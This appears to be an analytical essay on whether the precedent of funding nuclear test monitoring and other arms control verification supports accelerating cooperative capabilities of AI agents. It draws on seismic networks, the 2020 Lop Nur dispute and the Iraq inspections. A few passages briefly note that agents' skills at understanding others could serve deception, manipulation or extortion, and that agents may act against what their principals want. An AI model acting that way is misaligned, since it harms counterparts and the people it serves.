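# Does the case for funding arms control verification carry over to cooperative capabilities of AI agents?

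## The argument from arms control to AI agents

Arms control consists of agreements between states to limit the weapons they build, test or deploy. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a study of how AI developers can back up claims about their own systems, notes that, unlike in domestic regulation, no outside authority can force a state to comply, so states generally rely on reciprocity, each keeping its side as long as the others keep theirs. Reciprocity requires information, because a government can respond to a violation only if it learns of one. Verification technology provides this information. It consists of the instruments and procedures that one party uses to check whether another is keeping an agreement, such as seismometers that detect underground nuclear explosions, satellites that photograph missile silos, and inspectors' visits to bases. Governments funded some of these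 tools, including seismic monitoring, before they had a treaty to verify.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps and chooses its own actions, usually on behalf of a person or organisation called its principal. As people and companies hand more tasks to agents, agents with different principals will have to deal with one another, for example by bargaining over a price, merging into one lane of traffic or dividing up a job. Researchers in the young field of Cooperative AI study how such dealings can leave everyone involved better off. A cooperative capability is something an agent can do that helps parties improve their joint welfare, such as understanding others, communicating or making commitments. If states were right to pay early for instruments that let rivals check on each other, perhaps funders would be right to speed up the development of capabilities that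 help agents cooperate.

### The argument step by step

Set out in full, the argument has four steps.

1. Rivals often fail to cooperate, even where both would gain, because neither can check what the other is doing.
2. Governments and other funders can pay for tools that ease checking before any agreement exists, and the tools then make agreement easier to reach.
3. Some capabilities of AI agents also make cooperation easier.
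4. Funders and developers should therefore promote those capabilities ahead of others.

Each of the four steps has support in print, but in different literatures, and no single publication seems to make the whole argument. The main reconstructed part is the inference to the conclusion. It holds only if cooperative capabilities share whatever made verification technology worth funding early, and that similarity still needs an argument.

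The claim about checking is familiar from arms control. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) applies it to AI, arguing that states might agree on how to regulate the technology and still struggle to verify that others comply, although verification is far from the only obstacle. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) give a more general version in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, the paper that set out the field's agenda. They draw on work in international relations which holds that rational parties fail to cooperate either because they lack information about each other or because they have a commitment problem and cannot make their threats or promises credible.

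Verification directly addresses missing information, but it helps with commitment problems only in combination with other measures. In Dafoe and colleagues' version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, two players gain 1 each if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gains 1.5 and the other loses 0.5. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Both already know this, so better information changes nothing in a single round.

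Detection does matter if the game is repeated. Suppose that each side cooperates until it detects a defection and then stops for good, that a defection is detected with probability *p* in each round, and that each side values a payoff in the next round at a fraction *d* of its value now. Lasting cooperation is then worth 1/(1 − *d*) to each side, and steady cheating is worth 1.5/(1 − *d*(1 − *p*)). Cooperating is at least as good as cheating if *d* is at least 1/(1 + 2*p*). (This is a textbook calculation that uses the paper's payoffs, but it does not appear in the paper.) If detection is certain, a *d* of one third is enough. If the chance of detection is one in ten per round, *d* must be at least five sixths, and if detection is impossible, no *d* below 1 is enough. A better instrument raises *p*, so parties who care less about the future still have reason to cooperate. The calculation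 assumes that there are no false alarms and that the injured party responds when it detects a defection.

It also leaves out the security risk to the state being inspected. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), an essay against a race to build superhuman AI, summarises a paper by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman on why arms control is rare. Ideally, verification would reveal only whether a state complies, but in practice it also reveals things that an enemy could use. Coe and Vaynman regard this transparency-security trade-off as a primary reason arms control fails. Their finding narrows the second step of the argument, because a tool that merely lets rivals see more may leave them no closer to agreement. The useful tools are the ones that prove compliance and reveal little else.

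Some writers on AI support the third and fourth steps. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, counts "coordination-enabling applications" among three especially promising kinds of AI for managing catastrophic risks. A fuller version gives the example of automated negotiation that helps laboratories and nations find alternatives to racing, and argues for accelerating such applications instead of waiting for them. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in the field, takes a similar view of agents' capabilities.

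A few publications come close to linking the two parts of this argument. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* lists both automated negotiation and confidential verification of deals. BlueDot Impact's *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI*, a unit of an online course, includes readings on both technology timing and cooperative agents. Neither settles whether the reasons for funding verification also apply to agents. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* comes closest to the conclusion. It proposes grants, prizes and purchase commitments for helpful AI capabilities, including AI that helps parties make agreements, but does not use arms control verification to support the proposal.

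### Differential technology development

The second and fourth steps rely on differential technology development, which means reducing risk by changing the order in which technologies arrive, chiefly by speeding up those that make others safer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea, and Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, argues for it from the poor record of bans. He takes seriously Bostrom's conjecture that, as long as research continues, somebody will eventually obtain every important capability within reach. He finds that bans on technology have sometimes slowed things down, but none has been completely effective. If a dangerous capability will arrive anyway, policy can still influence when it arrives relative to other technologies. For example, cryptographers are building encryption that can withstand quantum computers before anyone has one able to break today's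 codes.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, distinguish three kinds of technology worth advancing early. Sandberg and Dafoe are co-authors, so the literatures on timing and on cooperative agents share people as well as ideas. Sandberg explains that safety technologies reduce the harm of another technology by modifying it, as carbon capture does for a coal plant, or as the coded locks that the United States began fitting in the 1960s do for nuclear weapons. Defensive technologies lower the risk without changing the underlying technology; his example is the seat belt. Substitute technologies deliver the same benefit at less risk, as solar power does when it replaces fossil fuel.

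Sandberg counts trustworthy verification methods among the safety technologies, though they fit the category less well than his other examples. A coded lock acts on the bomb itself, whereas a seismometer affects only what governments know. This matters because Sandberg, following earlier work on technological fixes, expects a fix to succeed where the technology itself largely embodies the link between problem and solution, where people can judge its effects by fairly uncontroversial criteria, and where research can improve on an existing technical core. A seismometer meets the last two conditions quite well, but it falls short on the first because any safety it brings depends on what governments decide to do.

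Sandberg's favourable conditions for the strategy partly concern foresight, because somebody has to judge in advance whether a technology will do good, and such judgements can go badly wrong. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no value in the work and let him publish it, and American engineers later used a translation in designing a stealth bomber. Sandberg concludes that the strategy works best for technologies whose effects are mainly direct. He expects it to work less well where effects are indirect, and for general-purpose technologies, which are hard to predict and have both good and bad uses. He does not apply this warning to cooperative agents, but an agent's skill at reading other people looks, on its face, more like a general-purpose technology than a seismometer does.

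He adds that research policy must be able to speed up the technology, that the technology must reduce the risk, and that its makers must be able to make the technology itself safe. He is more optimistic about funding, because one willing funder is enough to start a beneficial project, even if all the others misjudge it. But a harmful project can also start if just one funder wrongly thinks it beneficial, so he also wants evaluators to pool what they know.

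### Tools, agents and four groups of capability

Dafoe and colleagues distinguish two kinds of AI research that can serve cooperation. One develops tools that foster cooperation, such as translation software, reputation systems and algorithms for group decisions. The other develops agents that can themselves cooperate, such as self-driving cars and personal assistants. Two negotiators who share a translation program understand each other better but still decide for themselves, whereas an agent that negotiates for one of them makes some of the decisions. Dafoe and colleagues expect agents to take over more and more of the work of cooperation from people, until self-driving cars, for instance, coordinate directly with one another.

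Verification technology is a tool, so the argument from arms control applies reasoning about tools to agents. Anyone who makes this argument has to show that no difference between the two undermines the case for funding.

Dafoe and colleagues sort the capabilities that cooperation requires into four groups, and use road traffic to illustrate them.

Understanding means taking account of how others will behave, and of the beliefs, preferences and abilities behind their behaviour. A self-driving car needs understanding to recognise that a pedestrian who is walking fast and looking at a phone may not have noticed the car. Understanding matters even between parties who want the same thing. A researcher who would join a colleague on either of two projects may still pick the wrong one if she does not know which the colleague prefers.

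Communication lets parties share what they know and agree on a joint plan. For example, a self-driving car has to interpret the gesture of a police officer waving it through a junction. The more the parties' interests conflict, the less they can trust what they tell each other, since each may gain by misleading the other.

Commitment means binding oneself to a course of action in a way that others can believe. A driver may make room for another driver who wants to cross several lanes, but only if that driver will keep moving and not stay in the gap. Even a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma is solved if one side can credibly promise to cooperate if and only if the other does.

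Institutions are the rules, norms and organisations that shape everybody's choices at once. A congestion charge, for example, changes what each person gains from driving at rush hour, without drivers having to bargain with each other.

Most of the capabilities in the first three groups are skills of agents, but the classification also includes properties of hardware. Dafoe and colleagues list trusted hardware that can verify observations as a candidate for an advance that might favour cooperation over coercion (getting something from another party by threats or force). So verification instruments are among the cooperative capabilities, as well as being part of the precedent for promoting them. A result that holds for trusted hardware need not hold for an agent's ability to guess what its counterpart is thinking.

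### What an agent can do, what it tends to do, and two meanings of "dual-use"

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities* distinguishes cooperative capabilities (what a system can do) from cooperative propensities (what it tends to do). An agent's behavior depends on both. One agent may be able to work out a fair division of a gain but still tend to press for all of it. Another may be inclined to share but lack the skill to find a division that both sides would accept. Better skills help the second agent and its counterparts, but they may make things worse for the first agent's counterparts.

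A seismometer records tremors and has no tendency to bargain one way or another, so the distinction between capability and propensity doesn't really apply to it. In arms control, the propensities belong to governments. With AI agents, some of them belong to the system that a funder is helping to improve, and research that raises a capability may or may not change the propensity too.

The literatures on arms control and on cooperative agents also use "dual-use" for different pairs of purposes. In arms control, the pair is civilian and military. *The Manhattan Trap* summarises work by Vaynman and Volpe, who compare dual-use technologies by how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses and by how deeply the technology is integrated into a country's armed forces and civilian life. The essay argues that AI's military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish and that AI is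 deeply integrated into both spheres, and concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

In the literature on cooperative agents, a dual-use capability is one with both cooperative and coercive uses, and the harmful uses also include deception and manipulation. The abstract of a seminar in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Directions in Cooperative AI* series (2022) uses "dangerously dual-use" in this sense, to describe skills that can be used both to reach agreement and to exploit others.

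The two senses vary independently. Suppose a shopping agent can infer the highest price a customer would pay. It can use the estimate to find a deal that suits both sides, or to take nearly all the gain for the seller. Both uses are civilian, so the skill could be harmless in the arms controller's sense and troubling in the other. Anyone who claims that verification hardware is less dual-use than agents' skills has to name the pair of purposes they mean and apply the same pair to both. The claim is plausible, but it needs testing case by case.

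### Five questions for comparing the cases

Whether the precedent carries over depends on particulars that differ from one technology to the next. Five questions bring them out.

1. Who acts on what the tool provides? An instrument reading goes to officials, who can doubt it, ask for more evidence or decide to do nothing. An agent may draw an inference and act on it before its principal has seen either. The more the agent decides, the more the outcome depends on its propensities, and on whether these match what the principal wants. Dafoe and colleagues leave that match largely to alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend.

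2. What else can people or agents use it for? A precedent for funding something with few harmful uses would lend little support to funding something with many. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) illustrates how the answer can vary even among verification methods. Ways to attest how much computing power a developer used in training a model probably do nothing to advance AI itself, whereas methods that examine a model's properties might uncover abilities its developers did not know about. On the side of agents, Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, observes that a better grasp of other minds may enable cooperation and also deception.

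3. Do all parties get it? Forethought gives the example of AI that finds mutually beneficial trades or treaties, which a country might want its rival to have too. Dafoe and colleagues make wide distribution part of their central hypothesis, that large and broadly distributed gains in cooperative competence tend to improve welfare. They reason that gains in coercive skill largely cancel out when everyone makes them, while gains in cooperative skill add up. If only one side improves, nothing on the other side cancels its new coercive skill, and the hypothesis no longer covers the case.

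4. Can its users bound it and withdraw it? *Against racing to AGI* (2025) identifies the accidental disclosure of sensitive information as a central impediment to many forms of verification. States can respond by restricting where an instrument stands and what it records, and an inspected state can end the visits if the arrangement goes wrong. For AI capabilities the corresponding worry is that somebody takes a permitted model and trains it further into a prohibited one, a risk that Forethought acknowledges in its own proposal. If no one can limit or recall a capability, a mistake about its effects costs more, and the case for promoting it has to be correspondingly stronger at the outset.

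5. Would anyone build it without support? Additionality is the difference that support makes, compared with what would have happened anyway. If nobody has a commercial reason to build a given monitoring instrument, public money may decide whether it exists at all. If companies are already developing an agent's skill for their own products, a grant may bring it forward by a few months or change nothing. *Cooperative AI*, a forum post for newcomers to the field, makes this point about the capabilities that could also serve deception and extortion: developers outside the field are building them already. The post's suggestion is that the field should study these capabilities and steer how they develop, which is a different job from supplying more of them.

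## Seismic monitoring of nuclear tests

The seismic network for detecting nuclear explosions is probably the argument's most favourable precedent in arms control. Governments paid for instruments and rehearsed their use for decades before they agreed on a full test ban. The network belongs to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna, which is preparing to verify the 1996 treaty. The treaty bans every nuclear explosion, but it cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. According to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), 179 states are now parties, but nine of the 44 are not, including the United States, China and Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023.

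States have set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. The CTBTO's monitoring network explains at most part of that decline, because the Soviet Union last tested in 1990 and the United States in 1992, years before the CTBTO certified its first station in 2000.

### From a tremor to a bulletin

On 12 February 2013 North Korea exploded a nuclear device underground, and the seismic waves shook seismometers at dozens of the CTBTO's stations (Oleson 2015, *Beyond the bomb*). A seismometer records only how the ground moves. Many stations are arrays, groups of seismometers spread over an area, because combining their recordings brings out weak signals. In theory, an array of 16 can detect a signal a quarter as strong as a single seismometer needs (Kitov 2026, *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*), though the gain in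 practice is smaller.

The recordings go to a data centre in Vienna. Software there compares the average strength of the ground motion over a short window with the average over a long one, and logs an arrival when the ratio passes a set level. This method works for any kind of tremor, but it uses little of the information that distinguishes one tremor from another. Waves reach nearby stations before distant ones, so another program can search for a place, time and magnitude that would account for the arrivals at several stations. Analysts correct the resulting automatic list of events and add those the software missed. Kitov estimates that about 60 percent of the events in the final bulletin started out on the automatic list.

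Telling an explosion from an earthquake takes further evidence. Depth is one clue, because many earthquakes start far below the reach of any drill. Another is that an explosion tends to produce strong compressional waves, which squeeze the rock along their path, and weaker shear waves, which shake it sideways. Even a clear explosion may be chemical, so the network also samples the air for radioactive traces. Weeks after the 2013 test, a station at Takasaki in Japan detected radioactive xenon, a gas that can seep out of an underground chamber.

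CTBTO's staff screen out events that look natural and send governments a reviewed bulletin. Randy Bell, then director of the data centre, told Oleson that the staff do not decide whether an event was nuclear, and that member states determine whether anyone has violated the treaty. The treaty's drafters chose this arrangement. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, contrast it with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose secretariat makes such assessments. Each government therefore needs experts of its own. Norway's government, for example, takes advice from NORSAR, the seismological institute where the three authors worked.

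### The reach of the network

When complete, the International Monitoring System will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, according to Alaska Native News' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system*. More than 90 percent of the system is ready, and the CTBTO certified a new station on the Antarctic Peninsula on 5 October 2026. The plan includes 170 seismic stations. The other stations detect underwater sound, record very low-frequency sound in the air, or collect radioactive particles and gases.

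According to CTBTO (2026), the system can identify an event as consistent with a nuclear test if its explosive yield is at least about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb. Stations register much smaller tremors, and the limit varies by location. Near a known test site, analysts can compare a new signal with recordings of earlier explosions. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites an estimate by two experts at an American weapons laboratory that this comparison may reveal underground explosions of a few tons or less.

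All 188 signatories can obtain the monitoring data, whether or not they have ratified the treaty. Some lacked the means to use it, so in 2025 donors paid for equipment in eight states, including Bangladesh and Yemen, according to CTBTO's *Voluntary Contributions* (2025). Rival states receive the same bulletins, and a state that hosts one station gets the readings from all the others.

The host states own and staff the stations, so they can stop cooperating. Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, told the Russian journalist Chernenko in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* that Russia still runs the 32 facilities on its territory and transmits their data. China's record is less clear. The US State Department reported in 2020 that China was blocking access to its sensors, according to PISM (2026), a Polish research institute. A host's power to withdraw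 makes the system safer to join, but it also gives a state that might cheat some control over the evidence.

### Three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union came close to a comprehensive test ban in early 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the negotiators discussed sending inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. The visits would have reassured the inspecting country but also given it a chance to spy.

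Daley describes each number as a political judgement about how much remaining doubt a government should accept, and no seismologist had derived either one. Researchers could estimate how many tremors a year would remain ambiguous, but not how many of them it was safe to leave unexamined. The gap between three and seven was one obstacle, and the two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. They eventually signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

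Better instruments would have narrowed the range of ambiguous events but would not have ended the argument, because opponents of a treaty can always point to the remaining doubt. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification, gives the example of muffling an explosion in a large cavity. Opponents of a ban stressed that this was possible, while supporters stressed how difficult it would be.

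### Twenty years of rehearsal

In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, in which seismologists from both sides of the Cold War worked out how to monitor a ban that did not yet exist. The group first reviewed research, then designed a shared system and tested it. In three worldwide trials, held in 1984, in 1991 and from 1995, countries exchanged and processed seismic data. Ringdal, the group's scientific secretary throughout, and his co-authors report that the results formed the basis of today's network.

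National projects contributed to this work. From 1968 the United States paid for a large seismic array in Norway, partly because the geology there was good for recording Soviet tests. In the 1980s Norwegian and American scientists developed a much smaller array to monitor events up to 3,000 kilometres away, and other countries copied the design.

When negotiations finally began in 1994, the diplomats could draw on a system that the experts had largely worked out. This shortened the negotiations, and the diplomats finished the treaty in two years. This history is good evidence that governments can usefully fund verification before they have an agreement. It is weaker evidence that verification leads to agreement. For most of those twenty years the group's progress led to no ban, and Ringdal and colleagues attribute the treaty to a window of political opportunity. Daley adds that the group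 worked within an existing arms control system.

### When compliance pays

Suppose a state gets 0 if it complies, gains *g* if it cheats undetected and loses *L* if caught. If the network detects cheating with probability *p*, cheating is worth (1 − *p*)*g* − *pL* on average. The state therefore does better by complying when *p* is greater than *g*/(*g* + *L*).

With *g* = 2 and *L* = 3, the detection probability has to exceed 0.4. With *g* = 7 and the same loss, it has to exceed 0.7. A network that catches half of all violations would deter a state with the smaller gain but not one with the larger. Other states would have to raise the loss from 3 to 10.5 to lower the required probability for the larger gain to 0.4.

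Seismologists can change only *p*. The loss depends on what governments do after a detection, and they may do nothing. Suppose they respond to only half of the violations they detect. The state with *g* = 2 then complies only if *p* exceeds 0.8. For *g* = 7, *p* would have to exceed 1.4, which is impossible for a probability, so even a network that detected every violation would not deter that state.

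False alarms matter too, because a state that expects punishment anyway has less reason to comply. If a compliant state faces a one in ten chance of the same penalty, the required probability for *g* = 2 rises from 0.4 to 0.46. Work on distinguishing earthquakes from explosions therefore supports compliance, as more sensitive instruments do. VCDNP's *Strengthening Monitoring and Verification in Support of the Nuclear Test Ban* (2024), an account of a seminar in Vienna, gives an example. After two tremors in northern Iran led to speculation on social media about a nuclear test, CTBTO's data showed that the tremors resembled earlier earthquakes in the area.

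The 1963 dispute fits the same scheme. As an illustration, if 20 tremors a year had remained ambiguous and inspectors had picked among them at random, three visits would have given a 15 percent chance of reaching the site of a single secret test, and seven visits a 35 percent chance. Whether either chance was enough depended on what Moscow stood to gain and lose, which seismographs cannot measure.

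States also tend to learn less from smaller tests, which are the easiest to hide, so the gaps in an imperfect network matter less. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, which found that a state could use explosions below 100 tons for safety tests and to develop simple low-yield weapons, and explosions between 100 tons and a kiloton to improve its designs. Chinese scientists would probably learn more from each further test than American scientists would, because China has carried out 45 tests and the United States more than a thousand.

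A better seismometer raises *p* without giving its owner a new way to damage a rival or seize anything. A government could already threaten to respond to cheating, but the instrument makes it more likely to know when to carry out the threat. If both sides receive the data, each is more likely to be caught if it cheats.

### The disputed tremor of June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. The CTBTO replied the same day that its network had detected no event on 22 June 2020 consistent with a nuclear test. On 17 February another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 tremor from China's test site at Lop Nur, about 720 kilometres away. *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel,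 2026) reports that Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything other than an explosion. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests.

In a second statement on 17 February, CTBTO (2026) reported that its network had registered two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at that time. Both were far below the 500-tonne threshold, so the organisation could not determine their cause from this data alone. The two statements are compatible, since the stations detected the events but the signals were too weak to identify. NORSAR also examined the signal. Its head of seismology, Ben Dando, told Brumfiel that the ratio of the waves fitted an explosion, but that the signal was weak and came from a single station, so the event could still have been natural.

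Later work has not settled the matter. Kitov reprocessed the network's data for 21 to 23 June with a method that compares new signals with recordings of earlier events nearby. He found 30 candidate events in the wider region, 12 of them on 22 June. Analysts would still have to review these candidates, but most occurred during working hours, which suggests mining. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies compared satellite images of the site's northern tunnel area from before and after the alleged test and called the result inconclusive (*Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*).

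Yeaw declined to tell Brumfiel whether the US government had other intelligence, so outsiders cannot fully judge whether his confidence is justified. Officials and seismologists looked at much the same public evidence but set different standards of proof. The treaty allows on-site inspections only once it is in force, so nobody can demand one at Lop Nur until the missing states ratify. About 250 experts rehearsed an inspection in the Namibian desert in November 2026, as described in Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026).

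### Other uses of the instruments

Most other uses of the network are harmless or helpful. Some governments once wanted to reserve the data for test monitoring, but they changed their minds after the network recorded the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed more than 200,000 people. The CTBTO now works with tsunami warning centres, and scientists have used its data to study earthquakes, volcanoes and whale movements.

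Estimating the yield of a rival's test is more sensitive. Dando estimated that the magnitude reported for June 2020 would correspond to perhaps tens of tons of TNT, or to a much larger explosion if China had muffled it. Military planners could use such estimates to follow a rival's weapons programme and perhaps to justify building more weapons themselves. Seismometers are therefore dual-use in the arms controller's sense of having both civilian and military purposes. The harm still seems limited, because seismic waves reveal little about a country's weapons unless it detonates one, which the treaty forbids. Seismometers are hardly dual-use in the other sense, of having both cooperative and coercive purposes. The closest to a coercive use is an accusation based on a doubtful reading, which other governments can check against the shared data.

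Much of the detection would happen without the CTBTO. Seismometers are already funded for earthquake research and public safety, and many instruments outside the CTBTO's network recorded North Korea's tests. The United States also runs its own monitoring system and continues to improve it. On 30 September 2026 it set off an underground chemical explosion to get better at detecting small nuclear ones, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Public funding for the CTBTO, whose 2015 budget was about $126 million, has mainly paid for worldwide coverage and for records that every signatory can examine, including states that could never afford their own monitoring system. No company has an obvious reason to pay for that, so the shared network would probably not exist without government funding.

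## Inspectors and satellites: verification that also serves espionage

A seismometer hundreds of kilometres from a test site records explosions and little else of military value. But a missile in storage produces no seismic signal. To count missiles or find a germ-weapons laboratory, a state needs satellites or inspectors, and both also collect information that would help it in a war. The claim that verification technology has few harmful uses is therefore harder to defend for satellites and inspectors than for seismometers.

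### The trade-off step by step

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals seldom agree to limit their arms. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, and two rivals could in principle agree on whatever balance an arms race would produce and save the money. Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete, because a state could remove its rival's fear by letting inspectors look wherever they liked.

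The model has two states, one that might arm and one that wants to monitor it. The monitoring state can respond to arming with sanctions, weapons of its own or war. In each period, it offers a settlement of their dispute. The arming state decides whether to allow monitoring, whether to accept the offer and whether to invest secretly in weapons. An investment costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If it succeeds, the monitoring state finds out, and the arming state can demand better terms. If it fails, the monitoring state still notices the attempt with probability *τ*, which is higher if the arming state has allowed monitoring.

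Without a deal, the arming state stays closed and invests, and its rival either tolerates this or takes costly action. A deal saves both sides these costs. Call the total saving *S*. The monitoring state can offer up to *S* as a reward for compliance, but can withdraw it only if it learns of cheating. If a payoff in the next period is worth a fraction *δ* of the same payoff now, a deal can deter secret arming when

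*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

where *G* is how much better off the arming state would be with the new weapons than if its rival caught and punished it. The left side is the reward it can expect to lose, since cheating comes to light either by succeeding or by detection after a failed attempt. The right side is the expected gain from arming, less its cost. Like the compliance condition for nuclear tests, this sets a minimum probability of detection, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement.

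If spies and satellites already reach the minimum, the deal needs no inspections. Otherwise the arming state has to open up. If openness revealed only compliance, some level of it short of perfect monitoring would always support a deal, however tempting the weapons. But an inspector who checks a base for banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base. Openness then raises what the monitoring state could gain from a war or an arms race, and beyond some point it would rather use its advantage than keep the deal. That point is the maximum, called the security requirement. Where spies and satellites are not enough, a deal is possible only if the minimum does not exceed the maximum.

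So a state with nothing to hide may still refuse inspectors, because its rival cannot credibly promise not to exploit what they see.

Some invented numbers, not taken from Coe and Vaynman's article, illustrate the trade-off. Suppose a deal saves a state 4, and transparency *t*, from 0 to 1, reduces its security by 10*t*². The loss rises faster than *t*, assuming inspectors visit the least sensitive sites first. At *t* = 0.4 the loss is 1.6, so the state accepts the deal. At *t* = 0.7 it is 4.9, so the state refuses. If its rival needs 0.7 to feel confident, the two cannot agree.

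If engineers develop a tool that gives the same assurance but leaks half as much, the harm from leaks at a transparency of 0.7 falls to 2.45, which restores the deal. A tool that raised transparency to 0.9 but leaked at the original rate would raise that harm to 8.1.

### Inspections in Iraq

Tucker's *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* explains that after the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council required Iraq to dismantle its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) sent inspectors to check that it did. Foreign intelligence services could not verify this from outside the country. Iraq had hidden the extent of its nuclear programme before the war, and it concealed most of its biological programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

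The inspectors therefore needed access to places that mattered to Saddam's survival. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam, so an inspector who questioned its officers about hidden weapons could learn how his bodyguards worked. Meanwhile, the United States was helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, report that almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to an inspection request would endanger the regime.

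They had grounds for suspicion. Most of the evidence about spying comes from American newspaper reports in early 1999, which relied heavily on unnamed officials, and some of the evidence is stronger than the rest.

The interception of Iraqi radio traffic is the best established part, because the Clinton administration confirmed it. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reports that in 1996 and 1997 inspectors carried commercial equipment that picked up the coded communications of Saddam's innermost security forces. Analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States then interpreted the recordings. The Irish Times' *UN must `act firmly' on US spy charges* describes a later stage, first reported by The Wall Street Journal. In 1998 an American device sent the encrypted communications of leading Iraqi generals by satellite to the US National Security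 Agency, which passed some of the material back to UNSCOM.

A second operation is more damaging but less certain. UNSCOM had cameras at Iraqi sites, and in 1996 American technicians installed equipment to relay the pictures to its Baghdad headquarters. According to a Washington Post report summarised in Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, they hid antennas in this equipment to intercept microwave transmissions between Iraqi commanders and their units. The reporter, Gellman (1999), wrote that UNSCOM neither authorised this surveillance nor benefited from it. In CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence and said everything it did was to support UNSCOM. He would not say whether UNSCOM had known.

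Officials also disputed what the intelligence was for. In *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999), officials called it a by-product of the inspections and denied any joint effort with UNSCOM to overthrow Saddam. But confidants of Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, told Gellman (1999) that Annan had convincing evidence that inspectors had helped collect intelligence for American efforts to undermine the regime. The Christian Science Monitor's *Did US use the UN in bid to topple Saddam?* notes a conflicting report that Annan told senior staff he knew of no such activities. Coe and Vaynman write that the CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

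Arkin (1999) reported in *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose* that Saddam's sleeping quarters were one of the principal targets when the United States bombed Iraq in December 1998. Their location was therefore valuable to US military planners, though this does not show that inspectors supplied it.

Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction as a sign that it still had weapons programmes. Iraq had suspended them by 1996, but the United States invaded in 2003 to end them. Coe and Vaynman conclude that, if inspections had not endangered the regime, Iraq could have accepted them in full and there would have been no war. This goes too far, because by their own account Iraq planned to resume the programmes once sanctions ended, which gave it another reason to keep inspectors at a distance. According to an article from the Arms Control Association, Iraq also learned early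 that it risked little by defying inspectors. The case still shows that an outside power could use inspection equipment for espionage, and that fear of this gave Iraq a real motive to resist.

It also exposes a simplification in the model, where a state that stops admitting inspectors regains the security it had before it let them in. Saddam could send inspectors away, but they would still know the layout of any palace they had seen.

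### From battleships to missile factories

Coe and Vaynman also examine the interwar powers and the Cold War. Together with Iraq, these arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The stakes were therefore high, but Coe and Vaynman chose these cases, so we can't infer from them how often the trade-off decides whether states agree.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or aircraft. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, where spies and journalists could follow the work, so the Washington and London naval treaties managed without inspections. But an aircraft factory could quickly switch from civilian to military production, so a limit on aircraft would have required inspectors. The Allies had shown in defeated Germany that close supervision could work, but Britain refused it at home. In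 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and that this was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. Ministers feared that if France found out, it would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

During the Cold War, the United States usually demanded inspections and the Soviet Union usually refused them. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers with extensive inspections. But Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that US officials privately decided inspections of some production plants would not be in the US interest. The proposal failed. In 1972 the two sides concluded SALT I, which limited missile launchers and relied on satellites to count them.

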